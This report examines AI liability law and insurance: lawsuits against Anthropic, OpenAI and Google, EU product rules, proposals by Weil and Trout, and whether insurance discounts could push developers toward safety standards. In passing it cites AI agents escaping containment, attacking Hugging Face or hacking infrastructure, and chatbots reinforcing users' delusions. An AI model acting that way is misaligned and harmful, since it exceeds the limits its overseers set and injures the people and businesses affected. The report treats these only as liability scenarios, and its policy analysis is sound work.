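Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Suppose a developer isolates its test network, hires outside testers and does everything its most careful competitors do, but an agent still escapes and ruins $40 million worth of hospital scanners. In a negligence case the hospital would probably lose, because the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the agent caused the damage.

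The two rules also reward different precautions. Suppose an extra monitoring system would cost this developer $250,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the system would reduce the developer's expected liability by $400,000, so it would be worth buying. Under negligence, the developer already expects to owe nothing, so the system would save neither the developer nor its insurer any money.

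Product liability falls somewhere between strict liability and liability for carelessness. US lawyers often call it strict, but in many states a person who blames a product's design has to show that a safer design was practical, which can come close to proving carelessness.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion for pirated books

The largest known bill for an AI developer so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the company's use of pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. A trial could have cost the company hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express's *US judge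 approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, reportedly paying at least part of it from its own funds. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors and publishers will get about $3,000 for each eligible work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, and several have filed their own lawsuits.

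It seems too early to call the fight over fair use "yesterday's war", as a law lecturer quoted in the Los Angeles Times does. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that the settlement left the underlying question open. Copyright owners are still suing OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic could have avoided most of this bill by buying the books. An insurer that learned from the case would ask developers where they got their training data and might offer a large discount for good records, but that discount would not make the model safer.

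### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Claims about what a model does to people are much less settled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT was defective, encouraged their son's suicide and lacked proper warnings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blames his "misuse" of the product and says he broke its terms of use.

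In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other lawsuits, which Adam's father had opposed, and paused them until a coordinating judge could take over. The new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers on August 4, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding was still pending on October 16, when Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits that it expects to be added to the group.

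The plaintiffs' petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) blames design choices such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. If the plaintiffs win on these points, insurers could test chatbots for these features by running thousands of simulated conversations with distressed users, and charge less for a chatbot that challenges delusions and directs people to help.

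Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s because of the Raine lawsuit. So a lawsuit can change a product without an insurer being involved, although the bad publicity probably mattered too.

Some of the victims never used ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits for both estates claim that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's case continue while the Adams estate's case proceeds in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge noted that whether the model encourages harm to others is partly separate from whether it encourages self-harm.

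Three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University could matter even more for catastrophic misuse. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On November 25, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

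If courts accept these arguments broadly, a developer might owe little when a terrorist uses its model in an attack, and insurers would have little reason to reward safeguards against such attacks. But the argument that a developer couldn't have foreseen the harm is weaker for biological weapons than for a single shooting, because frontier developers publish the results of testing their models for biological weapons risks.

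Juries have sometimes made technology companies pay. EconoFact notes that in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million. But a car is plainly a product, so the verdict doesn't answer OpenAI's main objection.

### Wolf River and Section 230

Wolf River Electric is suing Google for defamation over a false search summary written by Google's AI. According to the complaint, one customer who saw the false claims cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River first put its losses at $24.7 million and later at $110 million to $210 million.

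According to The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh's blog, Wolf River's libel suit over Google's AI is stronger than earlier cases of its kind because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. (Public figures in the US have to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.) The blog's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that on January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The judge didn't decide whether Google owes anything.

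A US developer accused of spreading false information may rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information someone else provides. If a customer posts a lie about a restaurant on a review site, the restaurant generally can't sue the site. The protection doesn't cover information the service creates, even in part.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law's protection covers AI output. A developer can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. But Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the false claim. If that's true, it's hard to see who else but Google provided it. Google would have a better defence if its summary had accurately repeated a false claim from a news site. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law may not protect AI-generated content, but the Court didn't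 rule on the question.

A German regional court has already rejected a similar defence under German law. Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google argued that users could check the answers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and said that having to check them would make them pointless, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

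Section 230 matters less for the accidents that worry safety researchers most. If an agent broke into a port's computers, the harm would come from its actions, so the developer would have trouble invoking a law about publishing information. Plaintiffs may also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. State court juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes, even though those companies mostly host what other people post.

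### Losses that fall on the customer

When an AI system used by a business causes harm, people often sue the business rather than the developer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

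Air Canada could try to recover such a loss from its software supplier, but the contract may not allow it. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic limited most claims to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If a bank had paid $2 million over that period for a model whose mistakes cost it $30 million, it could recover at most $2 million. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

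Contracts can also move losses to the developer through an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for legal claims against someone else. Both companies promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright, with some exceptions. In return, customers agreed to cover certain claims caused by their own data or by their breaking the developer's rules.

When a developer's liability is capped, its insurer has less reason to reward ordinary reliability. Suppose the cap is $2 million and the developer's model has a 10% yearly chance of causing a bank to lose $30 million. Halving that chance prevents $1.5 million of expected harm a year but reduces the developer's expected liability by only $100,000. The bank bears the rest of any loss, so its insurer has more reason than the developer's to care which model the bank uses.

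Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is especially strong when AI harms third parties, because a developer can't negotiate with people it has no contract with. The owner of the wrecked cranes, for example, never agreed to any cap in the developer's contracts with its customers and could sue for the full $20 million.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so OpenAI couldn't use its Florida argument against a claim under the directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely.

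The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Developers can't use a contract to avoid this liability. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used solely for business. A dockworker hurt by a falling crane could sue under it, while the port and the trucking firms would have to rely on other laws.

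A developer also generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could help a developer whose model behaves in a way no test had revealed, and it reduces the reward for research into unknown dangers.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses with losses that the product rules don't cover therefore still depend on each country's own law.

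### Weil's case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks developers should owe much more for catastrophic harm than they do now. He and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. A government can tax carbon because it can measure emissions, but nobody can measure the risk from an AI model well enough to tax it in advance. Governments can instead make developers pay for harm after it occurs, and let them decide which precautions are worth the cost. This also requires less political agreement, since a developer that correctly believes its model is safe will pay little.

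*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. It also recommends allowing larger punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to deal with catastrophes that nobody could insure.

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove what caused the harm. Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to trace AI harm to a particular system. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable cause within about ten days. But OpenAI had the agents' records and chose to investigate. It would be much harder to assign blame if a terrorist had used three chatbots, a textbook and a model downloaded to a laptop. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the developer's expected liability would fall by three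 quarters, and so would any premium discount.

In a large enough catastrophe, even the richest developer would be unable to pay all the damages it owed. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore proposes setting the cap on liability well above what developers could pay themselves and requiring them to carry insurance, as governments do for nuclear power. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would lead to safer designs, and expects that developers would mostly respond by scaling back their activity.

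The worst catastrophes might leave no victims to sue and no court to hear their case. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for these risks when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose a flaw in a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $50 million accident first. If courts would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, a developer deciding whether to release the model would expect to pay $1 billion for the catastrophic risk, which equals the expected harm.

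Current US law would probably prevent such an award. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the example, nine times the $50 million compensation is $450 million, less than a twentieth of the award needed. California and New York also don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself, and the threat of them wouldn't change its premium. The method also works only if a dangerous model causes a smaller accident first. A model that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe would never trigger the payment.

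Heavier liability could also discourage useful work. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents $500 million of illness a year, causes $50 million of harm through bad advice, and earns its developer $20 million. If the developer had to pay for all of that harm, it would withdraw the chatbot, and the public would be worse off. Weil and colleagues would partly address this by easing liability for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

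Weil and Arnold also accept that liability can produce too many lawsuits in fields like medicine, where patients often suffer harm even when everyone is careful. They worry less about excessive lawsuits over extreme accidents, which are rare and easy to recognise. If a developer had to pay when its agents hacked a port, it would have good reason to contain those agents better but little reason to withdraw its medical chatbot.

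## How much insurance do the largest AI developers have?

A developer that loses a lawsuit pays from its insurance or its own money. The best-known figure for a large developer's AI insurance comes from anonymous sources who disagreed with each other.

### OpenAI's disputed $300 million

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal, that figure came from people familiar with the policy, but another person told the Financial Times that the amount was significantly lower. They all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

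OpenAI may be able to use more insurance than the $300 million. Both it and Anthropic also have traditional business policies, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the same report. Those policies might cover some AI losses, though the insurers could dispute the claims.

Even if the higher figure is right, OpenAI's cover was small for a company of its size. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compares it with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors. The cover was about 0.5% of that amount.

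The figure is also more than a year old, although EconoFact was still relying on the Financial Times account in May 2026. OpenAI has grown quickly since then, and in October 2026 a source told Reuters that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI may have bought more cover as it grew, or insurers may have become more cautious after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so outsiders may not get an official description of its insurance before then.

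### What Anthropic told investors

The evidence about Anthropic is firmer, but it doesn't include the amount of insurance. It comes from the registration statement that Anthropic published on October 26, 2026. A US company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks in this kind of statement, and investors can sue if it is misleading.

In the statement, Anthropic says its existing insurance may not cover all its possible liabilities from misuse of its models, the models' own behavior, or their use in high-risk settings. It adds that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to provide the cover it would need for a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* both quote this passage.

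Lawyers write these risk sections cautiously, so a company with excellent cover might still say that it could prove insufficient. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's statement about the whole insurance industry is more informative, because it describes a limit that the company couldn't remove by spending more. The quoted passages don't show whether Anthropic has more or less cover than OpenAI.

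Anthropic's own money is easier to measure. On June 30, 2026, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Before costs, it received about $91.6 billion from its share offering, which closed on November 20, and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). These sums total about $249 billion, not counting what Anthropic has earned and spent since June.

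Anthropic has already committed most of that money to other uses. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's committed spending at about $900.9 billion, and its contracts for computing capacity include one with Amazon that runs until 2036. Anthropic could probably pay a $5 billion court award without much trouble, but a $150 billion award would compete with payments it has already promised to its suppliers.

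### Paying without an outside insurer

A company that pays losses from its own funds is self-insuring, whether or not it planned to. Anthropic reportedly paid at least part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement this way. When a company self-insures, no insurer examines its precautions before a loss or can threaten to raise its premium afterward.

A company can also set money aside in advance. OpenAI has considered doing this with investors' funds, according to Insurance Journal. Estimating how much to reserve might make executives think harder about what could go wrong. But they also choose the amount, and they can later spend the money on something else unless the company puts it in a legally separate fund.

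OpenAI has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Suppose a developer puts $1 billion into a captive and pays it a $50 million premium each year. If nobody makes a claim, the captive keeps the premium and can use it to cover later losses. If one of the developer's AI agents damages a hospital's equipment, the captive pays for the damage, up to the policy limit.

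The captive is a separate company with its own regulator, so its parent can't freely take the money back. But the regulator mainly checks whether the captive can pay its claims, rather than whether the parent's models are safe. The captive's managers could refuse to cover a risky launch, but they work for the company that wants to launch.

A captive can give outsiders some influence if it buys reinsurance. Suppose the captive pays the first $500 million of any loss and reinsurers pay the next $500 million. The reinsurers would have good reason to ask for proof that the developer can contain its agents, because an escape could cause a loss above $500 million. They would have much less interest in whether a chatbot occasionally invents a refund policy, because the captive would probably cover that loss alone.

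Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, because a developer that pays all its own claims keeps its full incentive to prevent them, up to the amount it can pay. Trout notes that the size of the moral hazard from insurance depends mainly on the policy's limit, so $300 million of cover should do little to make a company as large as OpenAI careless. But if a self-insured developer's executives underestimate the chance of a disaster, no outside insurer will correct them by charging a higher premium. This is one reason to be wary of captives, and Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their owners, from satisfying any insurance requirement.

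### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The largest technology companies need an outside insurer less. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion, Microsoft about $88 billion, Meta about $62 billion and Amazon about $59 billion, according to their annual reports. Even Amazon could have paid Anthropic's copyright settlement with less than ten days' profit.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have already used captive insurers for internet-era liabilities, such as those from cyberattacks or social media, according to Liberal.gr. The summary doesn't mention Amazon or say how much any of these captives could pay for AI losses.

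These companies also have large businesses that don't depend on a single AI model. If a court ordered Google to withdraw its best model after an accident, Google would still earn money from search advertising while it paid the victims. A small laboratory could lose its only product and face the lawsuits at the same time. If its assets totaled $500 million, an award the size of Anthropic's settlement would be three times that amount.

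Anthropic and OpenAI are in between. They have far more money than a small laboratory, but both depend heavily on selling access to their models. Anthropic had raised $32 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor, and its settlement was less than 5% of that. An accident that also drove away its customers would be much harder to survive.

If Anthropic couldn't pay a court award in full, the victims generally couldn't collect the rest from wealthy shareholders such as Google and Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, and Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, according to Bercea. But shareholders in a US corporation generally can't lose more than they invested.

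### How much insurers could supply

A broker normally divides a very large policy among many insurers. To assemble $1 billion of cover, for example, the broker might need 40 insurers willing to risk $25 million each. Even an insurer with billions in capital may refuse to risk more than that on one customer.

Frontier developers are especially hard to insure because an insurer may already cover many businesses that use their models. If a fault in one model led to claims from all those businesses, the insurer would probably have to pay the developer's claim in the same year.

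The amounts below show how far the available cover falls short of the possible losses.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | The limit of Munich Re's AI performance policy |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| $400 million to $500 million | A loss at one company that insurers could absorb, according to Aon's Kevin Kalinich |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
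| About $20 billion | The most cover one company could assemble, according to Trout |
| Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | Potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies, according to specialist AI insurers |

The head of Testudo told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AI companies can't buy billions of dollars of cover anywhere, which seems to conflict with Trout's $20 billion figure. Both could be right if $20 billion is what insurers could in principle raise for one company, and Testudo's chief meant what they will sell for AI liability now. The $20 billion is best treated as a rough estimate, not an offer, and OpenAI's reported cover is at most 1.5% of it.

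Others in the industry also describe a shortage. Kalinich, of the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models, according to Insurance Journal. Nick Studer of Marsh sees too little capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom is creating, but he told the Wall Street Journal "that is changing", according to Hindustan Times. Brokers and AI insurers would profit from a bigger market, so they have reason to emphasize unmet demand. But Anthropic gains nothing obvious from telling investors that it may be unable to buy enough insurance.

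Insurers don't seem to be short of money for AI in general. They are competing to insure AI data centers, which Aon calls "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", according to Hindustan Times. A data center may cost billions of dollars, but an insurer can estimate the cost of rebuilding it, and a fire at one won't damage those in other states. By contrast, a model sold to millions of people could cause harm in many places at once, and the lawsuits might continue for years.

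More insurance capacity would probably help most with losses of a few hundred million to several billion dollars. Insurance lawyers point out in Bloomberg Law that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilizational scale, but most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic. For example, a $2 billion claim after an AI agent shuts down a group of hospitals would exceed OpenAI's reported cover but be well below Trout's ceiling.

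### Unwilling buyers and unwilling sellers

A developer might have little insurance because it doesn't want more or because insurers won't sell it more. The published evidence suggests that OpenAI had trouble finding sellers. The company considered self-insurance when insurers were reluctant to offer full cover. EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies have struggled to buy as much insurance as they would like, because insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous.

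Google, Microsoft and Meta may be less willing to buy outside insurance. A captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers, lets them avoid paying an outside insurer's expenses and profit on losses they could absorb themselves. This explanation is plausible, but they may also use captives because they had trouble finding cover for some risks.

Price can make the two cases hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover and thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year of a claim that would use all of it. It expects to lose $5 million a year. An insurer with little data might assume a 3% chance, which means an expected loss of $30 million. With a 30% loading, it would charge $39 million, or 3.9% of the limit. (Insurers call this percentage the rate on line.)

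A developer with $249 billion could survive a $1 billion loss, so it might refuse to pay much more than $5 million to insure against it. Its executives could then say that cover isn't available, while the insurer says that the developer won't pay a fair price. Anthropic's warning that it may be unable to get some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all" could mean either that the cover isn't available or that Anthropic won't pay what insurers consider fair.

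Developers may still buy some insurance that they don't need. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialty policies to major AI companies that want to reassure regulators and investors. Even a policy much smaller than the possible loss shows that an insurer has examined the risk and agreed to take some of it. Trout adds that large companies often buy insurance partly for services such as managing claims and preventing losses, which a specialist may do better than their own staff.

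Insurers' quotes would help show whether supply or demand limits how much cover developers have. If OpenAI asked 50 insurers for $2 billion of cover and they offered only $300 million in total at any price, the problem would be supply. If they offered the full $2 billion for $100 million a year and OpenAI declined, the question would be whether OpenAI had judged its own risk better than the insurers had.

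## Would cheaper coverage make a wealthy developer adopt a safety standard?

Suppose insurers did offer a large AI developer all the cover it wanted, and charged less if it met a published safety standard. The developer already has some reason to be careful, because an accident could cost it money that no insurer would pay back. Insurance will change its decision only if:

discount + business value of holding cover > cost of the standard − savings on the developer's own losses

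The business value of cover is what the developer gains from a policy besides claim payments, such as a contract with a customer that requires insurance. It counts as a reason to adopt the standard only if the developer couldn't get the policy without meeting the standard. The developer's own losses are those its policy won't pay for, including the deductible, any damages above the limit, and business lost when customers leave after an accident.

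Suppose the standard costs $30 million a year and saves the developer $22 million a year in its own expected losses, leaving a gap of $8 million. A $2 million discount wouldn't close that gap alone, but it would if the developer also made $7 million in profit from customers that require coverage. If the standard saved the developer $35 million of its own losses, the developer would adopt it even without the discount.

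### Two hypothetical policies

The dollar value of the discount depends mostly on how much cover the developer buys. The smaller policy below has a $300 million limit, the highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI cover. Its premium is 2.5% of the limit, within the 2% to 3% that Trout assumes is average for US property and casualty insurance as a whole. The larger policy has a $20 billion limit, roughly the most Trout thinks any company could assemble, and its premium is 10% of the limit because insurers would be nervous about it. Both policies assume a 25% discount for meeting the standard. They are illustrations, and no insurer has offered either one.

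| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $300 million | $20 billion |
| Premium before the discount | $7.5 million | $2 billion |
| Discount | $1.9 million | $500 million |
| Time Anthropic takes to earn this much revenue | 12 minutes | 2¼ days |
| Time Anthropic takes to spend this much on computing | 50 minutes | 9 days |

The last two rows use figures from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year on October 31, and its computing costs in the third quarter were about $5 billion. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, $500 million would be just under three days of revenue. The same discount matters less as a developer grows, unless the developer also buys more cover.

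Even a 40% discount on the smaller policy, about as much as nuclear insurers vary their premiums, would save OpenAI only $3 million, which is trivial for a company its size. If its AI cover is still anywhere near $300 million, insurers can't meaningfully reward it through lower premiums, however well they judge its safety.

The $500 million discount is small relative to a developer's revenue but more significant relative to its profit, because most of the revenue goes to suppliers and staff. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs, was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In the third quarter it was about 11% of revenue, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by thezvi, which works out at roughly $1.9 billion. At that pace, $500 million is about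 7% of a year's profit, enough for a finance chief to notice.

However, the discount is worth the full $500 million only to a developer that would have paid $2 billion for the policy. A developer that values $20 billion of cover at $1.6 billion a year would buy it at $1.5 billion but not at $2 billion. Before counting the cost of the standard, the discount leaves it only $100 million better off than if it had bought nothing. A developer that values the cover at $1.2 billion won't buy it at either price, so the discount gives it no reason to adopt the standard.

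Few developers are likely to value the cover that highly. With a 30% loading, a $2 billion premium means the insurer expects to pay about $1.5 billion in claims each year, which is equivalent to a 1 in 13 annual chance of losing the whole $20 billion. Executives who thought their own company's risk was that high would probably have slowed down already.

### What a standard might cost

A standard that required documents and a yearly audit might cost a few million dollars, which the larger discount would easily cover. The standards that safety researchers want would presumably require more, such as extra staff and testing, and sometimes a delayed release.

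Staff cost the least of these. If a safety engineer costs $1 million a year, including shares, the smaller discount would pay for about two engineers and the larger for 500, which is nearly a tenth of Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300 in September 2026.

Testing uses computing capacity that the developer could otherwise sell to customers or use for training. If a standard required Anthropic to spend 2% of its computing budget on safety tests, the cost would be about $400 million a year at the third-quarter rate, which the larger discount would also cover. But computing costs are still rising quickly. Anthropic expects its agreements with SpaceXAI alone to cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The larger discount would pay for five days of computing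 under those agreements.

Delays could cost far more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If a new model had caused all of that growth and a safety test had delayed the model by a month, Anthropic would have lost about $830 million of revenue. If it had then stayed a month behind its original growth path for a year, it would have lost about $10 billion.

This probably overstates the cost, because older products and new sales staff also bring in revenue. Much of the lost revenue, though not all of it, would be lost profit. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its computing costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Anthropic sells less in November, it still has to pay most of that month's computing bill.

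A $500 million discount could therefore pay for more staff and tests, and perhaps a delay of a few weeks. But if a test finds something alarming, the developer should hold the model back until it has fixed the problem, however long that takes, and the discount probably couldn't pay for that.

### Trout's $20 billion question

The standard argument for requiring companies to buy liability insurance is that they may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for a disaster they cause. Trout checked whether this applies to AI developers by asking which could pay $20 billion in damages. His figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some are now badly out of date.

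| Developer | Trout's figures | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $2 billion a year; valued at about $60 billion | Revenue of $81 billion a year; valued at about $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024; valued at $300 billion | Revenue of $50 billion a year; seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion |
| xAI | Revenue of $100 million a year; valued at $80 billion | Now SpaceXAI; SpaceX raised $75 billion in June |
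| Mistral | Revenue of about $30 million a year; valued at about $6 billion | – |

Trout concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion bill, but that it would plausibly bankrupt many of the startups. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, if their investors weren't too frightened by the disaster. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's backing and a supercomputer that might be worth billions.

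Anthropic could now pay $20 billion without needing its investors to stay calm. Including money from its share sales, it has had more than $200 billion to draw on. OpenAI could probably pay too, based on figures from The Paypers, although revenue and a hoped-for valuation are weaker evidence than cash. Mistral almost certainly couldn't, because its revenue would be only $3 billion a year even if it had grown a hundredfold since mid-2025.

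A much larger disaster could still bankrupt any of the startups, including Anthropic. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, so even an ordinary slump in demand could leave it short of money. But the amount it could pay has risen enormously, and commercial insurers can't supply much cover beyond it.

Trout had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem in earlier work, and he writes that he was surprised to change his mind. To explain why, he asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident, and then asks the same about $80 billion. His gut feeling is that they wouldn't.

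According to its accounts, Anthropic held more than $130 billion in June 2026, so a rule requiring it to hold $80 billion would have changed nothing. It held that money for its own plans rather than to compensate victims, and nobody can know how it would have behaved with less. But holding more money seems unlikely to make it more cautious.

Trout's question weakens the case for discounts less than it might seem to. A reserve stays the same size whether or not the company is careful, so there is no reason to expect it to change the company's behavior much. But a developer whose premium would rise by $500 million if it skipped a test has a reason to run the test. Trout's argument is a reason to doubt that a shortage of money to pay victims is the main obstacle to safety, but it isn't evidence that developers ignore prices.

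### The race for market share

Trout thinks competition distorts developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness does. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Those valuations make sense only if investors expected an enormous market. Startups that lose ground to competitors may lose the funding they need to survive, so their managers probably worry more about falling behind this year than about a disaster that may never happen.

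Competition pushes developers to fix everyday faults such as hallucinations. But work on preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and a rival that skips that work can spend the money on a more capable model.

As evidence that developers neglect safety work, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after releasing the model. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey he cites, about 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but it all dates from 2025 or earlier, and the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than company spending.

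As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators in but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about safety, so if even Anthropic won't slow down alone, an insurance discount would have to be very large to persuade other developers to do so.

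If investors value a yearly saving at ten times its size, a discount of $500 million a year is worth $5 billion. That is a third of 1% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, or about 28 cents on an $83 share. By comparison, the shares fell $14.33 on their first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. If executives thought a standard would weaken their market position enough to lower the valuation by even half of 1%, they would turn the discount down.

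The same arithmetic can also give a developer a reason to adopt the standard. If the standard cut the yearly chance of a company-destroying accident by 0.1 percentage points, that would be worth $1.5 billion a year to shareholders, three times the discount. Trout similarly points out that the standard model of judgment-proofness counts only a company's current assets and leaves out the future profits it would lose in a bankruptcy.

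A developer worth $1.5 trillion already has a larger financial reason to avoid disaster than any insurer could give it. If it still rejects a precaution that works, its executives probably either don't believe the risk is real or are more afraid of falling behind competitors. An insurer might help convince them of the risk, because they can learn from a high quote how an outsider with money at stake judges it. It can't do much about the fear of falling behind unless competitors face the same terms.

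### Contracts, investors and directors

Insurance coverage could also help a developer win customers, reassure investors and protect its directors. There is decent evidence only for winning customers, and most of it concerns small companies.

According to Trout, AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses. This gives insurers some power even over rich developers. But these are ordinary policies, and there is no clear public example of an insurer refusing to sell one to a frontier developer because the developer hadn't met an AI safety standard.

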